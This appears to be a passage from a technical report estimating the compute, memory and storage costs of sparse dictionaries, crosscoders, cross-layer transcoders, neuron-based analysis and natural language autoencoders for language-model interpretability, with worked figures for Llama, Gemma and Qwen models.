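Such latents are mainly used for circuit analysis, which traces how the latents active on a prompt influence one another and the model's answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks for Copenhagen's counterpart. With separate dictionaries, the trace contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. A CLT replaced the whole path with latents at layer 1.

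The CLT's shorter trace is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the longer trace, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforced each other through later layers. The CLT's trace omits this interaction. If the interaction also occurs in the language model, the CLT gets the right answer through a different computation than the model does.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder has one set of n latents for all L layers. Each latent adds up evidence from every layer and helps reconstruct every layer:

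z = ReLU(W_enc,1 x_1 + … + W_enc,L x_L + b_enc)

x̂_l = W_dec,l z + b_l

Here x_l is the activation at layer l. A latent has the same value in z for all layers, but its decoder direction can differ between layers. This matters because Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents' directions drift substantially through the model.

A crosscoder has L encoder matrices and L decoder matrices, each with n × d entries, for a total of 2Lnd weights. L separate dictionaries of width n have the same number of weights and take the same computation to train, but contain L times as many latents. For Llama-3.1-8B, a crosscoder with 1,048,576 latents would have 275 billion weights, 32 times as many as the single-layer dictionary.

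Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the shared latents justify the extra computation on an 18-layer model. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate dictionaries. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice the computation to reach the same loss. That loss penalises a latent for every layer it writes to, so it measures how simply the latents describe each layer on its own. When the researchers instead counted each active latent once for the whole model, the crosscoder had a large advantage. Crosscoders are therefore an inefficient use of computation for studying a single layer, but a much better use of it for following a concept through many layers.

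Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found that crosscoder latents are shared across fewer layers than their decoder weights imply. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight layers of four small language models. To find out which layers each latent depended on, they set one layer's activations to zero at a time and measured how much the latent's value changed. On a scale from 1, for dependence on a single layer, to 8, for equal dependence on all of them, the average was about 2, while the same measure applied to the decoder weights gave more than 7. The latents therefore contributed to the reconstruction of nearly every layer but depended on the activations of only about two. Those that depended on one layer mostly detected surface patterns such as digits and closing brackets. The crosscoder also reconstructed activations less accurately than separate dictionaries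 did, explaining 78.1% of the variance on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 87.0%.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder predicts the output of a feedforward layer from its input, so its latents can stand in for that layer's computation. In a set of per-layer transcoders, each latent writes only to its own layer. In a CLT, it also writes to all later ones:

z_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

ŷ_l = W_dec,1→l z_1 + W_dec,2→l z_2 + … + W_dec,l→l z_l

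Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, and ŷ_l is the prediction of that layer's feedforward output. Each layer has its own n latents.

The number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers. In a three-layer model, latents at layer 1 need three decoder matrices, those at layer 2 need two, and those at layer 3 need one. With the three encoders, this makes nine matrices, while per-layer transcoders have six. For L layers, the totals are

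CLT: Lnd + L(L + 1)nd/2 = L(L + 3)nd/2

Per-layer transcoders: 2Lnd

and the ratio between them is (L + 3)/4. At 32 layers, the CLT is 8.75 times as large.

With 1,048,576 latents at every layer, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Llama-3.1-8B would have about 2.4 trillion weights, 300 times as many as the language model. At 16 bytes per weight, the weights, gradients and Adam's averages would take 38 TB, the combined memory of about 480 H100s. If the CLT had 1,048,576 latents in total, or 32,768 per layer, it would have 75 billion weights. Published widths may be per layer or in total, so the same number could describe two CLTs for this model that differ 32-fold in size.

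### What sparse kernels save

Decoders make up most of a CLT, so skipping inactive latents reduces computation by far more than the sixfold limit for a single-layer dictionary. At six FLOPs per weight and token, dense training of the CLT with 2.4 trillion weights on 8 billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, or 80,000 GPU-hours at 400 trillion FLOPs per second. If only the encoders' forward pass remained dense, the arithmetic would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly 50 times less. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not use sparse kernels, estimated a possible reduction by a factor of up to half the number of layers, which is 16 here. The reduction would be about that large if the encoders' backward pass also stayed dense, as it may with JumpReLU.

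Memory traffic reduces the gain. Each active latent in the CLT has 16.5 decoder directions on average, and a sparse kernel has to fetch all of them. With 64 active latents per layer, the kernel reads 277 MB per token, compared with 0.5 MB for the single-layer dictionary. In the forward pass, an H100 would spend about an eighth as long on these reads as on scoring the latents, and the backward pass needs more. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, EleutherAI reports that the best sparse kernels already run at about 95% of the speed that memory bandwidth allows, so faster kernels can't remove this overhead.

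*Cross-Layer TopK* reports a 2.9-fold speed-up on a CLT for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, far below the arithmetic limit of nearly 60-fold. At 400 trillion FLOPs per second on each of the 128 GPUs, even the dense arithmetic would have taken only about 0.09 seconds of each 1.025-second step. Memory traffic and communication, which sparse kernels reduce less, probably took up most of the step.

Draye and colleagues found that, for a JumpReLU CLT with 32 times as many latents per layer as activation entries, sparse decoding was faster than dense decoding below about 100 active latents. With 8 times as many latents, the threshold was about 20. Their CLT for Llama-3.2-1B fell below 100 active latents a third of the way through training, so the earlier steps took the full compute of dense decoding.

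### More activations to store and send

A CLT needs the input and output of every feedforward layer for every token. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 64 vectors, or 524 KB per token, so 8 billion tokens would take about 4.2 petabytes instead of 66 TB. Even for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, storing the activations for 1 billion tokens takes more than 130 TB, according to *The Circuits Research Landscape*. Draye and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of up to 3.6 by storing activations as compressed 8-bit numbers, but the conversion to 8 bits introduced a 12.5% error.

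*Cross-Layer TopK* describes streaming the activations instead. The buffer holds 163,840 tokens, which at 72 vectors per token take about 97 GB in 16-bit format. A buffer for a single-layer dictionary would need 1.3 GB for the same number of tokens. EleutherAI's CLT library has no buffer and trains on each layer's activations as the language model produces them. This saves memory but rules out shuffling. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, however, reports less stable training but little effect on the finished dictionary.

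A CLT also needs more communication between accelerators. Ameisen and colleagues give a fixed share of each accelerator's memory to weights, so an accelerator does the same amount of arithmetic whether it trains part of a CLT or part of a per-layer transcoder. But its part of the CLT contributes to predictions for many layers, and the accelerators have to add up their contributions for each layer. The CLT therefore needs L times as much network bandwidth per accelerator, and Ameisen and colleagues advise spending more time on optimising the network.

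### Published costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train CLTs for two Gemma 2 models, assuming that H100s run at half their peak speed. The table compares these estimates with the training runs by Draye and colleagues on Llama-3.2-1B and in *Cross-Layer TopK* on Qwen3-8B. The weight counts come from the formula above.

| Language model | Latents in total | Weights | Training tokens | Accelerator time |
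|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.05 million | 20 billion | 300 million | 136 H100-hours |
| Gemma 2 2B (estimate) | 2 million | 67 billion | 1 billion | 210 H100-hours |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.18 million | 94 billion | 3.2 billion | about 4,900 GPU-hours |
| Gemma 2 9B (estimate) | 5 million | 403 billion | 3 billion | 3,844 H100-hours |

The Qwen3-8B run would take 39 hours on 128 GPUs, assuming the published 0.355 seconds per step is for 8,192 tokens and stays constant throughout. Without sparse decoding, it would take 111 hours.

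Ameisen and colleagues estimate 3.8 × 10^20 FLOPs for the smaller model and 6.9 × 10^21 for the larger, both within about 5% of the totals calculated at six FLOPs per weight per token. The assumed GPU speed is less certain. Draye and colleagues' GPUs averaged at most about 75 trillion FLOPs per second, and at that rate the CLT for Gemma 2 2B would take roughly 1,400 H100-hours instead of 210.

Per-layer transcoders can take much less compute to train. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 H200-hours, or 28 each. Many groups could also train a small CLT. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a GPT-2 small CLT with 589,824 latents, trained on 100 million tokens. By the same formula, this CLT has only 3.4 billion weights.

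Anthropic's CLTs were larger. Ameisen and colleagues trained one with 10 million latents on about 3 billion tokens from an 18-layer research model, and another with 30 million latents on about 16 billion tokens from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The larger CLT left 21.7% of the variance unexplained, with an average of 235 active latents per token. Anthropic has not published the size of Haiku's activations, so we can't use the formula to calculate how many weights the larger CLT has.

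### How Gemma Scope 2 limited the cost

McDougall and colleagues, who trained multi-layer dictionaries for Gemma Scope 2, report that the amount of data in a batch grows in proportion to the number of layers, because each token has an activation at every layer. In a simple implementation, computation and the number of weights both grow with the square of the number of layers. A variant of Gao and colleagues' sparse kernels reduced the growth in computation to roughly linear, but the number of weights still grew with the square.

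They trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and at two widths, about 262,000 and 524,000 latents. If these widths are totals for all layers, the wider CLT has about 9 billion weights on the 1B model. A CLT of the same width on the 27B model, which has 62 layers and longer activation vectors, would have about 92 billion.

For all five model sizes, the crosscoders cover just four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Each latent reads from one of these layers and writes to that layer and the later ones in the group, a design that researchers call weakly causal. If the latents are divided evenly between the layers, each has one encoder direction and an average of 2.5 decoder directions. Such a crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,048,576 latents in total, would have 15 billion weights. That is less than twice as many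 as the single-layer dictionary and a fifth as many as a 32-layer CLT of the same total width. The disadvantage is that a trace has to skip every layer between those four.

### Is a CLT better at equal cost?

The most striking comparisons give both designs the same number of latents, which favours the CLT because each of its latents has more weights. Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with a set of per-layer transcoders for the 18-layer model, each with 10 million latents in total. By the formula above, the CLT had about five times as many weights. On one example prompt, the average path from the input to the answer had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the transcoders. On another, the CLT had a replacement score of 0.61 and the transcoders 0.37. This score measures how much of the prompt's influence on the answer passes only through latents, not through reconstruction errors.

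Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs were better than ordinary transcoders on some measures and comparable on others. They explain that each CLT latent takes more compute, but a CLT makes up for this by needing far fewer latents for the same performance. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues instead matched the number of weights. Their CLTs for GPT-2 had 32,768 latents per layer, and their ordinary transcoders had 131,072. The CLTs generally had better replacement scores at the same sparsity, but the transcoders were not dramatically worse.

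The advantage may also depend on the kind of model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares both designs as replacements for the feedforward layers of an image-recognition model. Their accuracy was very similar, and the CLT did slightly better in only some tests.

With sparse kernels, only the encoders are dense, so a CLT and per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents take almost the same arithmetic. A comparison at equal computation would therefore favour the CLT more than these tests did, but sparse kernels would not change a comparison at equal memory. A team with limited hardware will probably have to choose based on memory, since at 32 layers the memory needed for a CLT could hold per-layer transcoders with 8.75 times as many latents.

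### Getting more from the same weights

A CLT can also waste capacity by spreading its active latents badly across layers. The usual TopK rule activates the same number of latents at each layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* instead ranks the latents of all 36 layers together and keeps the 360 highest for each token. Most of the harder middle layers then received 12 to 14 active latents, and the last layer received fewer than one on average. Unexplained variance fell only from 27.6% to 27.1%, but the replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617. A JumpReLU version left 41% of its latents dead, compared with 3% for the TopK versions. Each dead latent wastes more parameters when latents write to many layers.

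Improving reconstruction by adding latents takes more resources. In the same tests, doubling the number of latents per layer reduced unexplained variance by about 11% of its value. Doubling them in the largest CLT would add another 94 billion weights. The growth of the decoders kept the researchers from training anything wider.

### Cheaper designs

Several designs remove most of the decoder weights. The table shows their sizes for Llama-3.1-8B with 1,048,576 latents at each of its 32 layers.

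| Design | Weights |
|---|---|
| Full CLT | 2,405 billion |
| Each latent writes to its own layer and the next three | 661 billion |
| One decoder per latent, with shared maps between layers | 283 billion |
| One shared decoder per target layer (incremental CLT) | 275 billion |
| Per-layer transcoders with skip connections | 275 billion |

Limiting how many layers a latent covers is the simplest option, but the only direct test was discouraging. Lindsey and colleagues (2024) restricted each crosscoder latent to a window of neighbouring layers. As they widened the window from one layer to the whole model, the loss changed steadily, and no small window captured most of the benefit. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a full crosscoder that had fewer latents and used the same amount of computation. They also tested weakly causal crosscoders, whose efficiency fell between those of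 separate dictionaries and full crosscoders. They expected sparse kernels to help this design most because its decoders take most of the computation.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest shared maps, in which each latent would have one decoder direction and a d × d matrix for each pair of layers would convert it into a direction for the later layer. All latents would use the same matrices, so a 32-layer model would need 496 of them, adding only 8.3 billion weights. This would work well if concepts change direction between layers in the same way. The latents in the 2024 crosscoder drifted at very different rates, but that does not rule the idea out, because a single matrix can move some directions more than others. Nobody has published a test of shared maps.

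An incremental CLT shares decoders differently. All latents with the same index, one from each layer, use a common decoder direction at any given target layer:

ŷ_l = W_dec,l (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_l)

The program keeps a running sum of the latents' values and multiplies it by one decoder matrix per layer, so even dense training takes no more computation than training per-layer transcoders of the same width. On GPT-2, incremental CLTs performed about as well as per-layer transcoders with the same number of weights. With skip connections, they performed nearly as well as full CLTs. The researchers were still investigating this last result.

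A skip connection is a d × d matrix that predicts part of a feedforward layer's output directly from its input, leaving the latents to represent the rest. These matrices would have about 0.5 billion weights in total for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which is negligible at this scale. The evidence on whether they help is mixed. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections improved reconstruction in both transcoders and CLTs, and that on one prompt fewer latents accounted for the same share of influence. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, per-layer transcoders with skip connections also reconstructed GPT-2's activations better, but their replacement scores generally did not improve. The researchers suspect that the connections carry errors forward from earlier layers. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, skip connections helped overall, but less than a full CLT did.

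Demou and colleagues use a low-rank factorisation, which builds a large table of weights from smaller ones. The encoder weight for activation entry j, latent i and layer l is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of a product of three matrices:

E_jil = Tr(A_j B_i C_l)

All latents share the matrix C_l, so they no longer learn each layer's weights independently. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the crosscoder's explained variance from 78.1% to 86.3%, close to the 87.0% that separate dictionaries reached. The researchers also hid each layer's activations from the encoder 5% of the time, which penalises latents that rely on one layer. This roughly doubled the number of layers that latents depended on and lowered explained variance by only 0.2 percentage points.

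Demou and colleagues chose the sizes of A, B and C so that the factorised crosscoder had as many weights as an ordinary one. It produced better latents and took up to 10% longer to train. Smaller matrices would save memory, but the main tests don't show how much this would reduce quality. None of the dictionaries had more than 16,384 latents.

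## What does a dictionary for every layer cost next to the model itself?

Researchers usually want dictionaries for every layer so that they can follow a language model's computation from beginning to end. They often want three per layer, for the attention output, the feedforward output and the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a full suite with three per layer has 96 dictionaries. Developers can compare the compute needed to train such a suite with the compute they have already used for pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text.

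### From one dictionary to ninety-six

Training takes about six FLOPs per weight and token, both for a language model and for a dictionary without sparse kernels. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs

The dictionary in the running example has slightly more weights than the model, but it trains on 8 billion tokens, about 1/1,900 as many as the model. Training it therefore takes a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining, and the table shows how that fraction grows with the size of the project.

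| What the team trains | With sparse kernels | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| 96 dictionaries | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| The same at five levels of sparsity | 4.6% | 27% |
| The same, if one run in five fails and has to be repeated | 5.7% | 34% |

At 400 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU, training the 96 dictionaries would take about 4,600 GPU-hours with sparse kernels and 27,500 without, compared with 500,000 for pretraining the model. These figures include only arithmetic, so the optimiser and communication between GPUs would add to them.

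The language model also has to generate the activations. One full pass over 8 billion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPs, or 0.02% of pretraining compute, and can supply all 96 dictionaries. To share that pass, the team must either store the activations, which take 6.3 petabytes in 16-bit format, or train all the dictionaries at once, which takes about 13 TB of accelerator memory for the weights, gradients and Adam's averages. If the activations were generated separately for each dictionary, the forward passes would add another 0.9% and nearly double the total compute with sparse kernels. A reasonable compromise is to train the three dictionaries for each layer together, which adds about 0.3%.

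The share hardly depends on the size of the language model. A typical layer has about 12 × d² weights. If each dictionary has m times as many latents as the activation has entries, it has 2 × m × d² weights, and the three dictionaries for a layer have 6 × m × d². The suite is then about m/2 times as large as the model. With T training tokens per dictionary and D pretraining tokens, dense training takes roughly

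(m/2) × (T/D)

of the pretraining compute. In the running example m is 256, and the formula gives 6.8%. The true figure is 5.5% because Llama-3.1-8B also has weights outside its layers. A suite of 131,072-latent dictionaries, closer to what groups have released for models of this size, would take an eighth as much: 0.7% dense, or 0.1% with sparse kernels.

By this formula, a suite's compute looks small next to the model's training compute, partly because developers now train small models on so much text. A model of the same size trained on 1.5 trillion tokens would need the same dictionaries, but their compute relative to the model's would be ten times as high. The running example may also need 10 to 40 billion tokens to converge, which would raise the figures in the first two rows of the table by up to a factor of five.

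### Published suites

Five open suites cover all or most layers of a model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, by He and colleagues, describes the newest, Qwen3-Instruct SAE. Some of the dictionary counts below come from multiplying the numbers of layers, places and settings that each group lists. A blank cell means the group has not published the figure.

| Suite | Language models | Dictionaries | Latents in each | Tokens for each | Compute | Stored activations |
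|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | over 400; over 2,000 with sparsity variants | 16,000 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion | about 6 × 10^22 FLOPs | about 20 PiB |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 32,000 and 128,000 | | | none |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | over 9,000 with all variants | 16,000 to 1 million | | | about 110 PB |
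| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 544 | 32,000 to 128,000 | | | |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (June 2026) | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, nine layers of 8B | about 450 with sparsity variants | 16,000 and 65,000 | 5 to 9 billion | | |

Only Gemma Scope gives a figure for compute. For the others, the number of weights gives an estimate of compute per training token, but not the total. Llama Scope's 256 dictionaries have about 172 billion weights, so each billion tokens of dense training would take 1.0 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 0.14% of Llama-3.1-8B's pretraining compute. Llama Scope does not give the number of training tokens, but its estimate that saved activations would need about 2 TB corresponds to only about 240 million tokens, so the training runs may have been short.

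*Qwen-Scope* covers only the residual stream and has about 250 billion weights, which corresponds to 1.5 × 10^21 training FLOPs per billion tokens. Token counts are public for Qwen3-Instruct SAE, and dense training would have taken roughly 2.3 × 10^21 FLOPs in total, about 4% of Gemma Scope's compute. Even this strained the 14 GPUs available, and the project has so far covered only the residual stream in the first nine layers of the 8B model.

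### Checking Gemma Scope's total

Google DeepMind has described Gemma Scope's compute in two ways. In the paper, Lieberum and colleagues say that they used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The announcement by Lieberum and colleagues gives about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion weights and trained on 8 trillion:

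GPT-3: 20% × 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 6.3 × 10^22 FLOPs

Gemma 2 9B: 15% × 6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10^22 FLOPs

The two descriptions therefore agree. The second leaves out the compute that a larger model used to produce training labels for Gemma 2 9B, and including it would lower the percentage.

The list of released dictionaries provides a third check. At six FLOPs per weight and token, training one dictionary of every listed width at every listed place takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs. The release contains nearly five sparsity variants of each on average, so the total is between 5 and 6 × 10^22. This matches the official figure, which suggests that training was dense and that failed runs either were few or were not counted.

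Most of this compute went to a minority of the dictionaries. The narrowest, with about 16,000 latents, make up half of the release but took less than 5% of the compute. The six places with million-latent dictionaries, three layers in each of two models, took about 30%, partly because those dictionaries trained on 16 billion tokens instead of 4 or 8 billion. Half of the compute went to dictionaries of 131,000 latents at all three places in every layer of Gemma 2 9B. A team can therefore use narrow dictionaries to cover every layer with little compute, and train wider ones at only a few layers.

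The 15% also combines models with very different shares. By the same count, the dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B took about 10% of that model's pretraining compute, while those for Gemma 2 2B took about 45%. The smaller model's share is higher because Google trained it on only 2 trillion tokens and nearly half of the compute for its dictionaries went to the three layers with a million latents.

### Storage and Gemma Scope 2

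Gemma Scope's stored activations take up 20 PiB, or about 22.5 petabytes, which DeepMind compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. About 17 PiB of this holds 8 billion activations for every place in the 2B and 9B models. The rest went to the longer runs, the 27B model and spare tokens. The running example needs only 6.3 petabytes because it covers one model instead of two and uses 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers.

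For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes, nearly five times as much, and trained over one trillion parameters. They have published neither the compute nor the number of tokens. The storage gives a clue to the second. One token's activations at all the places that the suite covers in the five Gemma 3 models take about 10 MB in 32-bit format, so 110 petabytes would hold roughly 11 billion tokens. If each dictionary trained on 8 billion, one trillion weights would take

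6 × 1 trillion × 8 billion = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOPs

That is slightly less than Gemma Scope, but the real figure is probably several times higher. In the first suite, one dictionary of each width at each place adds up to about 220 billion weights, and including every sparsity variant brings the total to about a trillion. The "hundreds of billions" in DeepMind's announcement fits the smaller count. If the trillion for Gemma Scope 2 also includes only one sparsity variant per width and place, it leaves out most of the training runs.

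McDougall and colleagues saved compute by training dictionaries of only two widths, 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and two levels of sparsity at every layer. They trained other widths and sparsities at only four layers per model, and used a million latents only for the residual stream at those layers. They also used warm starts to shorten the runs for the chat models.

### The GPT-4 runs

For GPT-4, OpenAI did the opposite and trained very wide dictionaries at a single layer. Gao and colleagues plotted those runs at tiny fractions of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By their fitted law, a run using a ten-millionth of the pretraining compute gives a normalised error of 0.31, and one using a hundred-thousandth gives 0.24. Three hundred runs at a hundred-thousandth each, enough for three places in each layer of a 100-layer model, would take 0.3% of the pretraining compute.

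These fractions are small mainly because GPT-4's pretraining took so much compute and the dictionaries had far fewer than the billions or trillions of latents that OpenAI expects a full map to need. For the Llama model, a billion latents at one layer would take about 1,000 times as much compute per token as a million. With sparse kernels and only 8 billion tokens, that dictionary would take 9% of pretraining compute, and a suite of 96 would take nine times as much as pretraining. A suite could therefore take more compute than pretraining if it had to find nearly all of the model's concepts rather than just the common ones.

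### What a suite is for

The strongest argument for covering every layer is circuit analysis, which Lieberum and colleagues say requires a comprehensive suite of dictionaries. Many other uses need only one layer. For example, He and colleagues used one latent per model to make Qwen3 models refuse requests, at layer 18 in the 1.7B model and layer 19 in the 4B model.

Releasing a suite also spreads its cost over many users. DeepMind reports that Gemma Scope supported research on hallucinations, hidden knowledge in models and training safer models. *Qwen-Scope* describes uses closer to ordinary model development. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the researchers ranked the latents by how active they were, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, which stopped the mixing. They then penalised latents for the unwanted language during fine-tuning. For reinforcement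 learning, they amplified latents related to repetition to produce examples of endless repetition, which are otherwise rare, so that the model could learn to avoid it.

A dictionary could also directly reduce the computation needed to compare benchmarks. To find out whether two benchmarks test the same abilities, a developer would normally run many models on both. The Qwen researchers instead compare which latents the questions activate in one model. If a benchmark's questions keep activating the same latents, many of those questions are probably redundant.

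Good results with a latent do not show that a dictionary was the best use of the compute. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, the chosen latent raised Qwen3-4B's refusals of unsafe prompts from 68.5% to 95%. It also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%, so the model refused more of both kinds. McDougall and colleagues note that suites of dictionaries still take a lot of resources to train compared with probes and steering vectors, which researchers fit to a few examples of one concept. They list comparisons with these simpler methods among the open problems. A dictionary has a clearer advantage when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for.

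### Reading the neurons directly

Several groups argued in 2026 that researchers can avoid training dictionaries because a model's own neurons, the units in the middle of each feedforward layer, are readable. Llama-3.1-8B comes with 14,336 neurons per layer, or about 459,000 in total, while the suite of 96 dictionaries would have 101 million latents.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that feedforward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and use them to trace circuits. Cammarata makes the broadest version of the argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire. The essay disputes the superposition hypothesis, on which the case for dictionaries rests. One of the best-known examples of superposition was an image model in which the concept of a car seemed to spread into neurons for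 dogs. Cammarata, who helped find the example, points out that no later neuron recovers the car from that combination. In a version of the model with architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The exact shares depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

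The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. From a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is often easy to rule out. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's activations with ones that a model simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

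Researchers abandoned neurons as units of analysis mainly because many are active on unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, addresses this problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B is active on both a question about password cracking and one about the Bible. In both cases it adds the name John, which refers to the program John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

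Neurons have more mixed results on safety tasks. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. These are good results for a method that needs no training, although training a classifier for one kind of harm also takes far less compute than training a suite of dictionaries.

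The number of neurons to read may be a bigger obstacle than working out what each one means. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the loss to rise by 2.9% in each. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose about twentyfold. The 27B model has 21,504 neurons in each layer, so 21.5% is about 4,600 per layer. Even the 320 per layer that Tigges and colleagues kept are five times the 64 active latents of the running example. The comparison is loose, because neurons account for a feedforward layer's output while the example dictionary reconstructs the residual stream, and the dictionary's errors may also raise the loss by more than 2.9%. Still, a person who wants to read everything that matters on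 one token would have far more neurons to read than latents.

A model also has a fixed number of neurons, so a researcher cannot add more to separate a rare concept, whereas a wider dictionary might separate it. Neurons describe only the feedforward layers, not attention outputs. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, even though most of them represent related concepts. Neurons are still the sensible place to start for a team that wants to examine feedforward computations in a new model, because the team can test them before using any compute on dictionaries.

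### Describing activations in words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace the list of latents with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two language models together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The verbaliser writes a short text about an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

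Training begins with ordinary fine-tuning on summaries that Claude wrote, after which the verbaliser and reconstructor together explain 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately, and the finished NLAs explain 60% to 80%. Explained variance grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size takes many more steps than the last.

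Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report the method's total compute, but it can be estimated roughly from the method's structure for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The verbaliser would have 8 billion weights and the reconstructor about 4 billion, so the pair would be 40% larger than the example dictionary. The difference in compute per activation is much greater, because the verbaliser generates several descriptions of each activation. If it generates eight descriptions of 150 tokens, each of the 1,200 tokens takes about 16 billion FLOPs to generate, 48 billion to train the verbaliser and 24 billion to train the reconstructor. The total is about 1.1 × 10^14 FLOPs per activation, about 12,000 times as much as for the dictionary with sparse kernels.

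An NLA would therefore have to learn from far fewer activations. The compute for one dictionary would cover about 650,000 activations, and the compute for all 96 would cover about 62 million, still at a single layer. In return, the team gets text it can read immediately, without first working out what each latent means.

The descriptions have already been useful. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA's text suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the auditors to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The description thus helped them find the cause of the fault, whereas the Qwen researchers treated a similar fault by suppressing a latent. But NLAs also make up details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, an NLA may name a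 king the text never mentions. The auditors therefore looked for themes that recurred across neighbouring tokens and checked them with other methods, which adds work to each finding.

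## What does it cost to label and check millions of latents?

Training gives each latent two directions and an index number, but doesn't identify what the latent responds to. At five minutes per latent, one person would need about 44 years of full-time work to find this out for a million latents. Teams therefore ask a language model to write a short description, or label, for each latent. Writing the labels costs little, but checking them costs several times as much, and the cheap checks often fail to catch labels that are too broad.

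Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the usual pipeline:

1. Run a corpus through the language model and the dictionary, and record which latents are active on which tokens.
2. For each latent, select 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which it is active, some strongly and some weakly.
3. Show the snippets to an explainer model, with the active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.
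4. Give the label to a scorer model and test whether it can predict which other texts activate the latent.

### Collecting and sorting the examples

Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through their dictionaries. With the Llama dictionary, that would produce 640 million records, each containing a latent's number, the token's position and the latent's value. At about 10 bytes each, the records would take about 6.4 GB. They come out in text order, so the program has to sort them by latent and then by value, which an ordinary server can do in memory. Running the forward passes and the encoder would take about seven minutes on one GPU.

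Rare latents need far more text, because a concept that occurs once in a million tokens would supply only about ten examples in ten million tokens. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the latents in a 131,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B were never active on their sample. Only 1% were inactive on text closer to the dictionary's training data, so the choice of corpus matters as well as its size.

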